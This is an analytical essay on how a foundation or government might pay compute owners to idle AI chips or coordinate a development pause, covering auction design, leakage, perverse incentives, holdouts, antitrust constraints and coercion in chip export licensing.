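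One remedy is to pay every winner the same price, set by the lowest losing bid. A farmer with a single field then gains nothing by overstating the payment she needs. Her bid no longer affects what she is paid if she wins, and asking too much could lose her a contract she would have liked. Jack (2013), in *Private Information and the Allocation of Land Use Subsidies in Malawi*, tested this kind of auction for tree-planting contracts. Some landholders received their contracts through the auction and others through a lottery. The auction winners kept significantly more trees alive over three years, which cut the cost of each surviving tree by about 30%.

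An auction for idle chips could rank bids by the cost of removing one H100-hour of computing, using each cluster's past power readings to estimate how busy it had been. If the three owners in the example bid their reservation prices, the B200s would rank first at about $2.40, the H100s second at $3 and the A100s last at $5. A uniform offer attracts the A100s first and the B200s last. The readings would have to predate the auction's announcement, since owners could otherwise run pointless jobs to make their chips look busy.

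Bidding works best with many small sellers, but the market for compute has few sellers, and they are large. A company with a million chips might withhold some to raise the price of the rest. The US government faced the same danger when it bought back spectrum from broadcasters.

The farm programme also shows that owners may not renew their contracts if market prices rise. Enrolment peaked at about 36.8 million acres in 2007. American corn prices had roughly doubled in two years and were more than three times their 2005 level by 2012. As contracts expired, many farmers went back to growing crops, and by 2016 the programme had shrunk to about 24 million acres. Congress caused part of the fall by lowering the legal limit on enrolment, to 32 million acres in 2008 and later to 24 million. But enrolment was already more than 2 million acres below the limit in 2012, so the limit cannot explain the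 whole fall.

Farmers mostly waited for their contracts to end because leaving early was expensive. A farmer who broke a contract normally had to repay all the rent she had received, with interest, and pay damages. A chip contract with a similar clause would probably last its full term too, but few owners would renew it during a shortage.

A fixed payment for leaving chips idle can quickly fall behind market rents. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that rents for Nvidia's H200 chips rose 160% between January and October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. An owner that agreed in January to leave its H200s idle for that month's rent would have been receiving less than 40% of the market rate by October. Owners who foresee this will ask for a higher price at the start or for payments tied to an index of market rents.

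An index would protect the owner but raise the foundation's bill whenever compute became scarce. The parties would also have to agree on whose numbers to use. Andreessen Horowitz, relying on Ornn Data, put the rise in B200 rents at 120% by October, whereas Silicon Data's figures imply a rise of less than 20% by August. A real increase in the autumn may explain part of the gap, but Ornn Data and Silicon Data may also be tracking different kinds of rental.

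### How much of the restraint leaks away

Leakage occurs when the restricted activity moves to owners or places outside the contract. With chips, this happens mainly through the price. A foundation that buys chips and leaves them idle adds to demand, which raises the price. Some other buyers then buy fewer chips, but manufacturers also make more of them.

The split between these two effects depends on two elasticities. The supply elasticity *s* is the percentage by which production rises when the price rises by 1%. The demand elasticity *d* is the percentage by which other buyers cut their purchases, written as a positive number. Suppose the market starts in balance at *Q* chips a year, the foundation buys *B* chips, and the price rises by a small fraction *x*. Manufacturers make *sxQ* more chips, and other buyers take *dxQ* fewer. The foundation's chips have to come from these two sources:

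*B* = *sxQ* + *dxQ*

Solving for the price rise gives *x* = *B* / ((*s* + *d*)*Q*). The number of chips that other buyers go without is *dxQ*, which is therefore:

*B* × *d* / (*s* + *d*)

Each chip bought and left idle removes *d*/(*s* + *d*) chips from other users, and the remaining *s*/(*s* + *d*) is new production.

In an example where *d* = 0.5, a 10% rise in price cuts other buyers' purchases by about 5%. If factories cannot make any more chips, *s* = 0 and the fraction is 1, so a foundation that buys 100,000 chips takes all 100,000 away from other users. If *s* = 2, the fraction is 0.5/2.5, or one-fifth, so the same purchase takes 20,000 chips away from other users and manufacturers make 80,000 extra.

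The same reasoning applies to paying owners to idle chips they would have rented out, since their customers have to look elsewhere. At SpaceX's June rate, reducing the total number of chips in use by one for a year costs about $46,000 with no leakage and about $230,000 when *s* = 2. Both figures assume that every idled chip would otherwise have been busy, so the cost would be higher if some would have sat idle anyway.

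The formula assumes that all chips are interchangeable, that the foundation's purchase is small compared with the market, that the chips it buys stay idle, and that no single buyer or seller can set the price. The last assumption fits the market poorly, because Nvidia sells most AI chips and sets its own prices. If Nvidia kept its price fixed and made customers wait, each chip the foundation bought would delay the delivery of one chip to another customer until production caught up. A large purchase might also increase developers' demand, if they expected scarcity and ordered more chips than they needed.

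Time matters more than any of these. Factories that are already full cannot increase output much within a few months, so *s* starts close to zero and the purchase works well. Over several years, manufacturers can build new production lines and *s* rises, so a one-off purchase mostly achieves a delay. If the foundation later sold its chips, developers could end up with more compute than if it had never bought any, because the higher price would have led manufacturers to build extra factories. A compute reserve that eventually releases its stock would run the same risk.

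There seems to be no reliable estimate of either elasticity for AI chips. Rents rose sharply in 2026, which suggests that supply could not keep up with demand. But demand was growing so fast that it is hard to tell from the rise how much manufacturers respond to price alone.

Economists have argued over the size of the effect even for farmland, which is much easier to study. *Slippage Effects of the Conservation Reserve Program* (Wu, 2000) estimated that for every 100 acres of cropland retired in the central United States, farmers converted about 20 acres of other land to crops. *Slippage in the Conservation Reserve Program or Spurious Correlation?* (Roberts and Bucholtz, 2005) replied that Wu's method could not separate the programme's effect from other differences between regions. Wu's estimate implies leakage of about a fifth, compared with four-fifths in the chip example with *s* = 2.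 New factories can multiply the supply of chips, but farmers can bring only a limited amount of new land into use.

### Buying what is cheapest to leave unused

*Buy Coal!* (2012), by the economist Bård Harstad, proposes a way to avoid leakage when a group of countries wants less coal burned and other countries refuse to join. If the group burns less coal, the world price falls and the others burn more, and if it mines less, the price rises and the others mine more. Harstad's solution is for the group to buy barely profitable deposits in the other countries and leave them in the ground.

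Suppose coal sells for $80 a tonne and the group thinks each tonne does $20 of harm. A foreign deposit that costs $78 a tonne to mine earns its owner only $2 a tonne, so the group can buy it for a little more than $2 a tonne and avoid $20 of harm. A deposit that costs $40 to mine does the same harm but would cost over $40 a tonne to buy, so the group leaves it to its owner. The group also buys deposits that cost slightly more than $80 to mine, because their owners would open them if the price rose.

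Once the group owns every foreign deposit with costs close to the market price, a small rise in price no longer leads other countries to mine more coal, so *s* in the formula is zero for everyone outside the group. The group can then mine less at home without anyone replacing the coal. Harstad shows that, if deposits can be traded freely, the outcome is as efficient as a treaty signed by all the countries.

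The argument depends on nobody being able to manufacture a coal deposit. If a foundation buys a chip, the manufacturer can make another one at about the same cost. Nvidia's gross margin has been above 70% in recent years, so it would still profit on each additional chip even if the price fell sharply. The foundation would have to keep buying at close to the full price for as long as manufacturers kept producing.

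Old chips are the nearest match to a marginal deposit, because they earn little more than they cost to run. But an old chip does much less computing than a new one, whereas a tonne of coal from a poor mine produces about as much carbon dioxide as a tonne from a good one. Old chips are also no longer cheap. Even A100s, now six years old, cost more to rent in October 2026 than in January, according to Asianet Newsable.

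Harstad's idea applies better to things the chip industry cannot quickly reproduce, such as factories and high-voltage grid connections, which take years to complete. A foundation might buy a site with a grid connection from a developer that was struggling to raise money, and leave it empty. The small cloud companies that can borrow only with Nvidia's guarantee would be likely sellers, because many of them expect modest profits and could be bought out cheaply before they build. Nobody could replace the site quickly, so *s* would be low for a few years. It would then rise as other developers applied for connections elsewhere, some of them perhaps hoping to be bought out too.

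### Producing in order to be paid

Refrigerant manufacturers once earned more from destroying a waste gas than from selling their product. Making the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produces a small amount of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories in developing countries could earn carbon credits by burning the HFC-23 and sell the credits to companies in richer countries. One tonne of the gas counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

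A factory that made a tonne of the refrigerant HCFC-22 with 3% waste had 30 kilograms of HFC-23 to destroy. Destroying it earned credits for 351 tonnes of carbon dioxide, worth about €3,500 at €10 a credit. Burning the gas cost well under €1 for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. In *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?*, Wara (2007) estimated that factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant. Factories therefore had a reason to make more refrigerant than their customers wanted, and to run the process badly so that it produced more waste.

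The officials who ran the scheme had foreseen some of this. They gave credits only to factories that were operating in the early 2000s, only up to each factory's past production and only for waste of up to 3%. Within those limits, *Perverse Incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that some factories had produced less waste gas when they could not claim credits and more when they could. A related scheme in Russia had weaker limits. *Perverse Effects of Carbon Markets on HFC-23 and SF6 Abatement Projects in Russia* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) found that every such project there increased its waste gas to unprecedented levels once doing so earned more credits. The European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its carbon market in 2013.

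An open offer to pay for idle chips would create a similar incentive. At $5.27 an hour, an owner would earn about $46,000 a year per chip. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 1 at $12.9 billion, or about $59,000 per GPU including the buildings. A company could build a cluster, never switch it on, and recover that cost in about 15 months. It could profit sooner by leaving out the cooling and fast networking, which idle chips don't need.

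To avoid paying for land cropped only to qualify, the Conservation Reserve Program generally accepts only land that a farmer had cropped in at least four of six earlier years. A compute programme could similarly pay only for chips that were installed and running before its announcement, using serial numbers to identify them and power readings to support claims that they were running. This limit would keep out clusters built for the payment, but it would also exclude every new chip. Because manufacturers' output is growing so fast, the older chips would make up a smaller share of the world's compute each year. Extending the programme to newer chips would lead owners to expect another extension.

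The prospect of payment also affects what owners do before a deal is made. Harstad's *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (2016) models a forest owner and a buyer who wants the forest preserved. If the owner expects to be paid soon, she leaves the trees alone, and the buyer then has no need to pay. If no payment comes, she starts cutting. In the model, the forest disappears gradually, even though both sides would gain from a deal. An owner of AI chips who hopes to be paid to stop training has the same reason to keep training until the money arrives.

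## Targets, minimum participation and holdouts

A foundation that wants to reduce computing has to decide how large a reduction it needs and how many owners must agree before anyone is bound. It could set a quantity target, such as 2 million idle chips, and pay the owners who ask for the least money until it reaches that target. Or it could set a participation threshold, so that no owner has to comply until, for example, eight of the ten largest have signed. A government could instead impose a legal cap on everyone and let companies trade allowances under it.

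If an owner turns down a quantity target, the buyer has to look for chips elsewhere. If an owner stays out of a threshold contract, it may keep the contract from taking effect. Under a legal cap, an owner may refuse to buy or sell allowances, but it must still comply with the cap.

### A cap with voluntary trades

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a system of this kind for computing, to cut emissions and help smaller companies and academics. A governing body would cover every company that uses more than a set number of operations. Each year it would give these companies free "AI Allowances", measured in units of electric power, and heavily penalise any company that used more than it held. Companies could sell spare allowances or save them for later. The system would cover inference but not training, because Bornstein and Bedi think a cap on all computing would damage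 research.

A company's allowances are *A* = *O* × *B* × *C*, where *O* is the number of operations it performs, *B* is a benchmark for the power each operation should need, and *C* is an adjustment that is normally 1. A company that performs 100 operations against a benchmark of 10 units receives 1,000 allowances. If it needs only 8 units per operation, it uses 800 allowances and can sell 200. If it needs 12.5, it has to buy 250 more or cut back to 80 operations.

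Bornstein and Bedi prove that, in their model, companies compute less under this system. Performing *x* operations costs *ax*, and the losses from weak performance are 1/*x*^*k*, so a company does best at *x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)). Trading adds the allowance price *b* to the cost of every operation, because the company could have sold the allowance it used. This lowers the best *x* to (*k*/(*a*+*b*))^(1/(*k*+1)). With *k* = 1 and *a* = 0.01, the company performs 10 operations without trading and about 7 if *b* is also 0.01.

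The proof takes the price *b* as given, but allowances have a price only if they are scarce. A company that performs more operations would receive more allowances, so the total is not fixed. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall each year and the number of operations to fall with it, but operations would not fall if companies' efficiency improved as fast as the benchmark fell. Their system is therefore closer to an efficiency standard than to a cap on compute.

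If a cap fixed the total first, a foundation could help cheaply by buying allowances and never using them, as environmental groups have done with American sulphur dioxide permits. Nobody could replace the lost computing within the cap, although companies might still move abroad, which Bornstein and Bedi call "AI leakage".

### What the last sellers cost

An ambitious target can cost far more than a modest one, as the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found in 2016 and 2017, when it bought airwaves from television stations and sold them to mobile phone companies. Stations competed to sell in a "reverse" auction, and then phone companies bid to buy. If the phone companies' bids did not cover the cost, according to Fierce Network, the FCC had to lower its target and resume the stations' bidding from where it had stopped.

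| Airwaves cleared | Total price to stations | Price per megahertz (MHz) |
|---|---|---|
| 126 MHz, first target | $86.4 billion | $686 million |
| 114 MHz, second target | $54.6 billion | $479 million |
| 84 MHz, final result | $10.05 billion | $120 million |

TV Technology's *126 MHz Cleared at $86 Billion* took the first figure from the FCC's dashboard and quoted a Wells Fargo analyst whose firm had expected $35 billion. The second comes from Next TV's *Reverse Auction Closes With Broadcasters' New Exit Price at $54.6 Billion*, and the third from the FCC's closing statement, quoted on the website of Paul Milgrom, who led the team that designed the auction. In a speech after the close, Epstein, who chaired the FCC's auction task force, also put the final payment at more than $10 billion.

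Phone companies offered only about $23 billion in the first stage, so the FCC did not pay the $86.4 billion. By the fourth and last stage, it had cut its target by a third and the price had fallen by 88%. The 42 MHz it gave up would have cost about $1.8 billion per MHz, fifteen times the rate it paid for the rest.

The rules of the reverse auction explain the difference. The FCC offered each station a price that started high and fell round by round. As long as a channel was still available for it, a station could drop out and stay on the air. Once the remaining channels were full, the stations still in the auction could not leave and received the price on offer at that point.

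In a hypothetical city with ten stations on ten channels, one station would go off the air for $10 million, another for $20 million, and so on up to $100 million. The FCC first offers each station $200 million, then lowers the offer. If it wants five channels, the offer falls until the five most reluctant stations have dropped out to stay on the air. The last of them drops out at $60 million, so the other five receive $60 million each, or $300 million in total. If the FCC wants eight channels, only two stations can drop out, so the offer stops at $90 million and the total is $720 million. If it wants all ten, no station can drop out and each receives the opening offer, for a total of $2 billion.

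The price has to satisfy the most reluctant station that the FCC still needs, so more willing stations are paid more than they would have accepted. In practice, offers varied with each station's audience and the interference it could cause. According to Next TV's *FCC Auction's Biggest TV Station Payout*, there were 175 winners, and the largest payment, $304 million, went to a Chicago station. Broadcasters as a group earned much less than some had hoped. Forecasts in 2016 had run as high as $30 billion, Fortune (2017) reported.

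The FCC published its method for setting the first target in 2015 and announced the 126 MHz target before bidding began. A published target strengthens sellers because they can work out how much the buyer needs them. Suppose one company owns three stations, which would accept $30 million, $40 million and $50 million, and the FCC wants five channels. If the company keeps the third station out of the auction, only four others can leave and the offer stops at $70 million instead of $60 million. The company loses a $10 million profit on the station it withheld but gains a total of $20 million on the other two.

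A buyer can limit this power by committing to a budget and letting the quantity adjust, as the FCC did when it agreed to shrink its target. Concentrated ownership would make the problem worse for compute. If a programme needed 80% of the world's compute, any owner with more than 20% would know it could block the programme.

### An assurance contract among five owners

An assurance contract binds its signers only if enough others also sign. Crowdfunding sites work this way when they charge backers only if a project reaches its goal. Such contracts suit cases where each owner's restraint helps all the owners, for instance by lowering the risk of an accident that would damage the whole industry's reputation.

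Suppose five equal owners each give up 10 if they restrain their use of chips, and each owner's restraint is worth 4 to every owner, including itself.

| Owners who restrain | Gain to each who does | Gain to each who does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | none left out |

If only one owner restrains itself, it loses 6. If all five join, each gains 10, but an owner that stays out while the other four join gains 16. Whatever the others do, an owner is better off by 6 if it does not restrain itself, and if all five reason this way, none will. An owner that benefits from the others' restraint without restraining itself is called a free rider.

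A contract that binds only if all five owners sign removes free riding, because an owner that refuses gets nothing instead of 10. But the last owner to sign could demand up to 40 from the other four, since each of them gains 10 if it signs, and finish with 50. The owners can foresee this, so each may wait to be last.

An owner may also not bother to sign if it expects another owner to refuse. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed fixing this with a "dominant assurance contract". If the contract fails, an organiser pays a small sum to everyone who signed. Each owner is then better off signing than refusing, whatever the others do, as long as the contract needs every owner's signature. But the payment doesn't stop an owner from demanding extra money to sign.

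A threshold of four stops any single owner from blocking the contract, but it brings back free riding. If four owners sign, each gains 6 and the fifth gains 16. None of the four would leave, because the contract would collapse, and the fifth has no reason to join. The total gain is 40, compared with 50 if all five restrained. The fifth owner's restraint would be worth 16 to the other four together, so they could pay it the 6 it would lose by joining. But then every owner would want to be the one paid.

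A participation threshold can produce a holdout even when it is well below full participation. To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed ratification by industrialised countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with 36%, refused to ratify, so the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which had about 17%. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after agreeing terms with the European Union for joining the World Trade Organization.

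The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain at no cost will reach an efficient deal. Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson's *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (2000) adds an earlier stage in which people decide separately whether to take part. Those who take part then bargain perfectly, but many stay away in the hope that enough others will turn up. Dixit and Olson found that the chance of a deal can be very small in large groups, even when everyone would gain from one.

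The same reasoning applies to the five owners. Any three who turned up would find restraint worthwhile, so three are enough. If the owners cannot agree in advance who will come, and all choose the same odds, each turns up with a probability of about 31%, and the chance that at least three do is only 18%. With a fixed threshold of four, each owner signs with a probability of 80% and the contract takes effect 74% of the time. The higher threshold works better because each owner has more reason to think that its own signature will decide whether the contract takes effect.

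### Conditional restraint by AI developers

A developer that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, while everyone shares whatever safety the delay brings. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, called on all developers to pause large training runs for six months (Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

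Anthropic offered something closer to an assurance contract in June 2026. Its research institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and could prove it. The institute acknowledged that a credible pause requires specifying what starts it, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic did not set those terms or list the companies that would have to join, so no rival could have accepted the offer as it stood.

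The letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signers from the leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist. The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as quoted by Fortune (2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that they did not call for a pause. They signed as employees, so the letter did not commit any company. They asked for the means of verification that a conditional pause would need.

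Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes his proposal as three escalating steps. Independent evaluators would first work inside AI companies, then the companies would coordinate their pace, and finally governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators whether or not other companies did.

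Altman and Musk supported the call the same day, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not endorse it. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that developers already have a strong reason to correct their models, because customers will not buy a dangerous product. Meta could be in the position of the fifth owner if the others slowed down without it. Amodei seems to have expected refusals. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he wrote that regulation would work best because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

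Anthropic confirmed in its October prospectus that it would not slow down alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded from a close reading that the company would accept the evaluators on its own but wanted the rest to apply across the industry. He also found that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so these statements are probably a better guide to Anthropic's plans than its essays.

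The prospectus also suggests how expensive restraint could be. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, put Anthropic's cloud commitments at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, or roughly $45 billion to $64 billion a year, mostly in contracts it cannot cancel. Anthropic could use some of that capacity to serve customers during a pause in training if it found enough of them.

### What rivals may lawfully agree

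A contract to slow down together might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Under the rule of reason, courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against their harms. But they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. Felstead argues that a court could put a joint pause in that category.

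The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the others pause similar work until somebody solves the problem. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal agreement to pause carries a high risk. Separate contracts with the same auditor are easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back its competitors' products. Felstead observes that features such as commitment, verification and penalties make a pause effective but are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

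Antitrust law is a serious problem for assurance contracts, because each promise expressly depends on the others. Using a foundation as an intermediary may not help. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent the same demands to eight film distributors in a letter that named all of them. The Supreme Court found that the distributors had conspired, even though there was no direct evidence that they had agreed among themselves. A foundation would be safer paying each owner for restraint on terms that don't depend on the other owners, but then no owner would be assured that the others would take part.

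Safety is not an obvious defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. But according to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that the law protects limits incidental to legitimate cooperation. No court appears to have tested that view in a case about AI.

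European law can also apply to agreements that do not mention prices. Clubic cites a fine of about $1 billion on carmakers that had worked together on cleaner exhausts and agreed not to do better than the legal minimum. The case is only a partial guide because the carmakers agreed to do less for the public, while a pause is meant to protect it.

Companies also lack official guidance. The US agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They collected comments on a replacement until May 2026 but had issued nothing by July, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance by October. Its antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, had offered to meet any developer with a concern and had mentioned a 2014 statement on sharing information about cyber threats, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration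 And Antitrust*. That statement does not settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development or on release dates. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging".

Amodei had asked for a waiver that would let rivals discuss joint limits on pace, according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Congress has considered something narrower. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* cited a Bloomberg report that the proposal had been added to the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, also reported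 that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. Lawmakers were still negotiating the final bill at the start of December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The Banks and Schiff language, if it passes, would protect warnings between companies but not an agreement to slow down.

Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, also support a bill to protect joint work on AI security. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, however, described fears among lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies that an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company's current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not need one.

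Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. A letter would help but would not stop private plaintiffs from seeking triple damages or state attorneys general from suing.

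Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that orders developers to stop at specified danger levels, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy. Anthropic's draft federal bill would do part of this. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would cover only companies that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. They would have to test their models and admit outside evaluators, and the Commerce Department could ask a judge to block a model that posed an extreme risk. The bill would not limit the pace of development, and neither does the voluntary White House accord that six companies signed in September.

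### How much compute the signers would need

Even a lawful agreement would fail if too many chips stayed outside it. Two proposals from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates halting the development of superintelligent AI, help show where that threshold lies. Both rely on governments, but the same arithmetic applies to a private contract.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 operations and monitoring those above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. At peak speed, 16 H100s would need about a year to perform 10^24 operations, so an unmonitored group could barely reach the limit.

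Those limits are strict because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Barnett (2026) gives a looser guide in *The Closing Window*, noting that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train. He argues that the number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the total, since a regime can fail if outsiders have enough for one large training run.

If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, an agreement among the five largest owners, who hold 71%, would leave almost 6 million outside. If the signers held 99%, the remaining 200,000 would be enough for at least two frontier runs at once. To leave fewer than 10,000 outside, the signers would need to hold more than 99.95%. A single outsider with 10,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about two months at peak speed. Chips scattered among many small owners matter less, unless developers learn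 to train large models across many sites.

The required share also rises over time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips now would need about 1,100 in two years. A five-year contract with a fixed participation threshold could become too weak well before it ended.

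Partial coverage could still gain time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years. These estimates are rough and depend on who gets chips. According to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues, the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, but none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since halted shipments to China of the H200, the chip at the centre of that policy.

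A joint pause would therefore work better with a limit on the number of chips outside the agreement than with a minimum percentage inside it. For example, the contract might take effect only when no outsider has more than 10,000 chips. But any company with more chips than that could then block the agreement by refusing to join, as the last of the five owners could. Scher and colleagues propose offering reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure, and imposing economic sanctions if that fails. A private foundation could offer access to infrastructure but could not impose sanctions.

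## When consent is given under pressure

A foundation can only offer compute owners something in return for signing, while a government can also punish owners who refuse. An owner who signs under threat of punishment may later argue that it did not freely agree. Philosophers and judges have proposed different tests for when pressure invalidates consent, and these tests sometimes lead to different conclusions about the same contract.

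### Three tests of coercion

In *Coercion* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing a proposal with a baseline, the "normal and expected course of events". A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave a person worse off than the baseline, and an offer if refusing would leave her at the baseline and accepting would make her better off. Suppose a cloud company tells a customer to pay double or go without chips. This is an expensive offer to a new customer, who had no chips to begin with, but a threat to a customer with two years left on her lease.

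Nozick saw that "expected" can mean what will probably happen or what morally ought to happen. He imagined a slave whose owner beats him every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for a task. This is an offer compared with the slave's usual treatment, but a threat compared with the treatment he is owed. Nozick suggested using whichever baseline the person would prefer. By that rule the owner's proposal is a threat, but the rule helps less when the two sides dispute what they owe each other.

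Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) argues that one party coerces another if it makes a wrongful threat and leaves the other no reasonable alternative to giving in. Anyone applying this test must first decide what is wrongful, so two people who disagree about whether it is wrong for a government to withhold chips will also disagree about whether it coerced the buyer.

American contract law has a similar test for what the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of the law, calls duress. A party can cancel a contract if it signed because of an improper threat that left it no reasonable alternative. In *Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971), a parts supplier refused to keep delivering to a company that made radar sets for the US Navy unless the company paid higher prices and gave it another order. The company could not get the parts elsewhere in time, so it agreed, and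 later recovered the extra money in court. Duress law deals well with demands like this because the supplier threatened to break a contract it had already signed.

The law of duress gives less protection against threats to do something lawful. Pakistan International Airlines gave a small travel agency in Birmingham notice that it was ending their contract, and cut the agency's ticket allocation by four-fifths. The airline then offered a new contract if the agency dropped its claims for unpaid commission. The agency depended on selling the airline's tickets, so it signed. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld the deal because the airline had threatened nothing unlawful and genuinely believed that it did not owe the money.

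Hard bargaining and exploitation can both feel like coercion to the weaker side. Suppose a start-up needs chips within a week, and the usual rent is $5 an hour. If one of several providers insists on $5.50, it is bargaining hard. If the only provider with available chips asks for $20, and the start-up still expects to profit, the provider is exploiting it. Wertheimer's later book *Exploitation* (1996) uses the competitive market price as a measure of fairness in such cases. If a provider that already stores the start-up's data threatens to delete the data unless the start-up pays $20, that is coercion.

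The distinction affects the remedy. A court that cancels a coerced contract gives the victim back what it had before. Cancelling the $20 contract would leave the start-up without chips, so a regulator could help more by lowering the price.

### Chip licences that come with contract terms

Since 2023, the United States has required licences to send advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that American officials distrusted for its links with China. The companies accepted an assurance agreement they had negotiated with both governments. The New York Times reported that G42 would remove Chinese equipment from its operations. Brad Smith of Microsoft told Reuters that his company could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London. In December 2024 Axios reported that Washington had licensed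 chips for a Microsoft-operated site in the Emirates, on condition that Microsoft kept out people from countries under American arms embargoes.

Under Nozick's test, G42 faced a threat if the baseline is 2022, when it could buy the chips without a licence, but received an offer if the baseline is early 2024, when it needed a licence and might not get one. The American position is stronger under Wertheimer's test, because few people think that a foreign company has a right to American chips. G42 could also have bought weaker chips from Chinese suppliers. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company could not work with both sides.

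G42 would struggle to cancel the agreement for duress. The pressure came from the US government rather than Microsoft, but the *Restatement* recognises duress by outsiders unless the other party gave value without reason to know of it. Microsoft knew about the pressure, so that exception would not apply. However, G42 would still have to show that the threat was improper, and governments often refuse export licences lawfully.

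American land law has a test that applies to the condition itself instead of the pressure to accept it. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a state agency would let a couple rebuild their beach house only if they gave the public a right to cross their beach. The Supreme Court held that such a condition must serve the purpose that would justify refusing the permit. The rule protects landowners, so G42 could not rely on it, but the idea is useful for judging conditions on chip licences. A term that keeps Chinese companies away from the chips serves the same purpose as the licence. The 15% of revenue that the US government sought in 2025 for licensing Nvidia's H20 sales to China is much harder to connect with national security.

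In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended its controls to data centres around the world. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives a company based in China or another restricted country more than a set amount of computing. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at about 750 Nvidia H100s. At peak speed, that many chips would take about two years to perform 10^26 operations.

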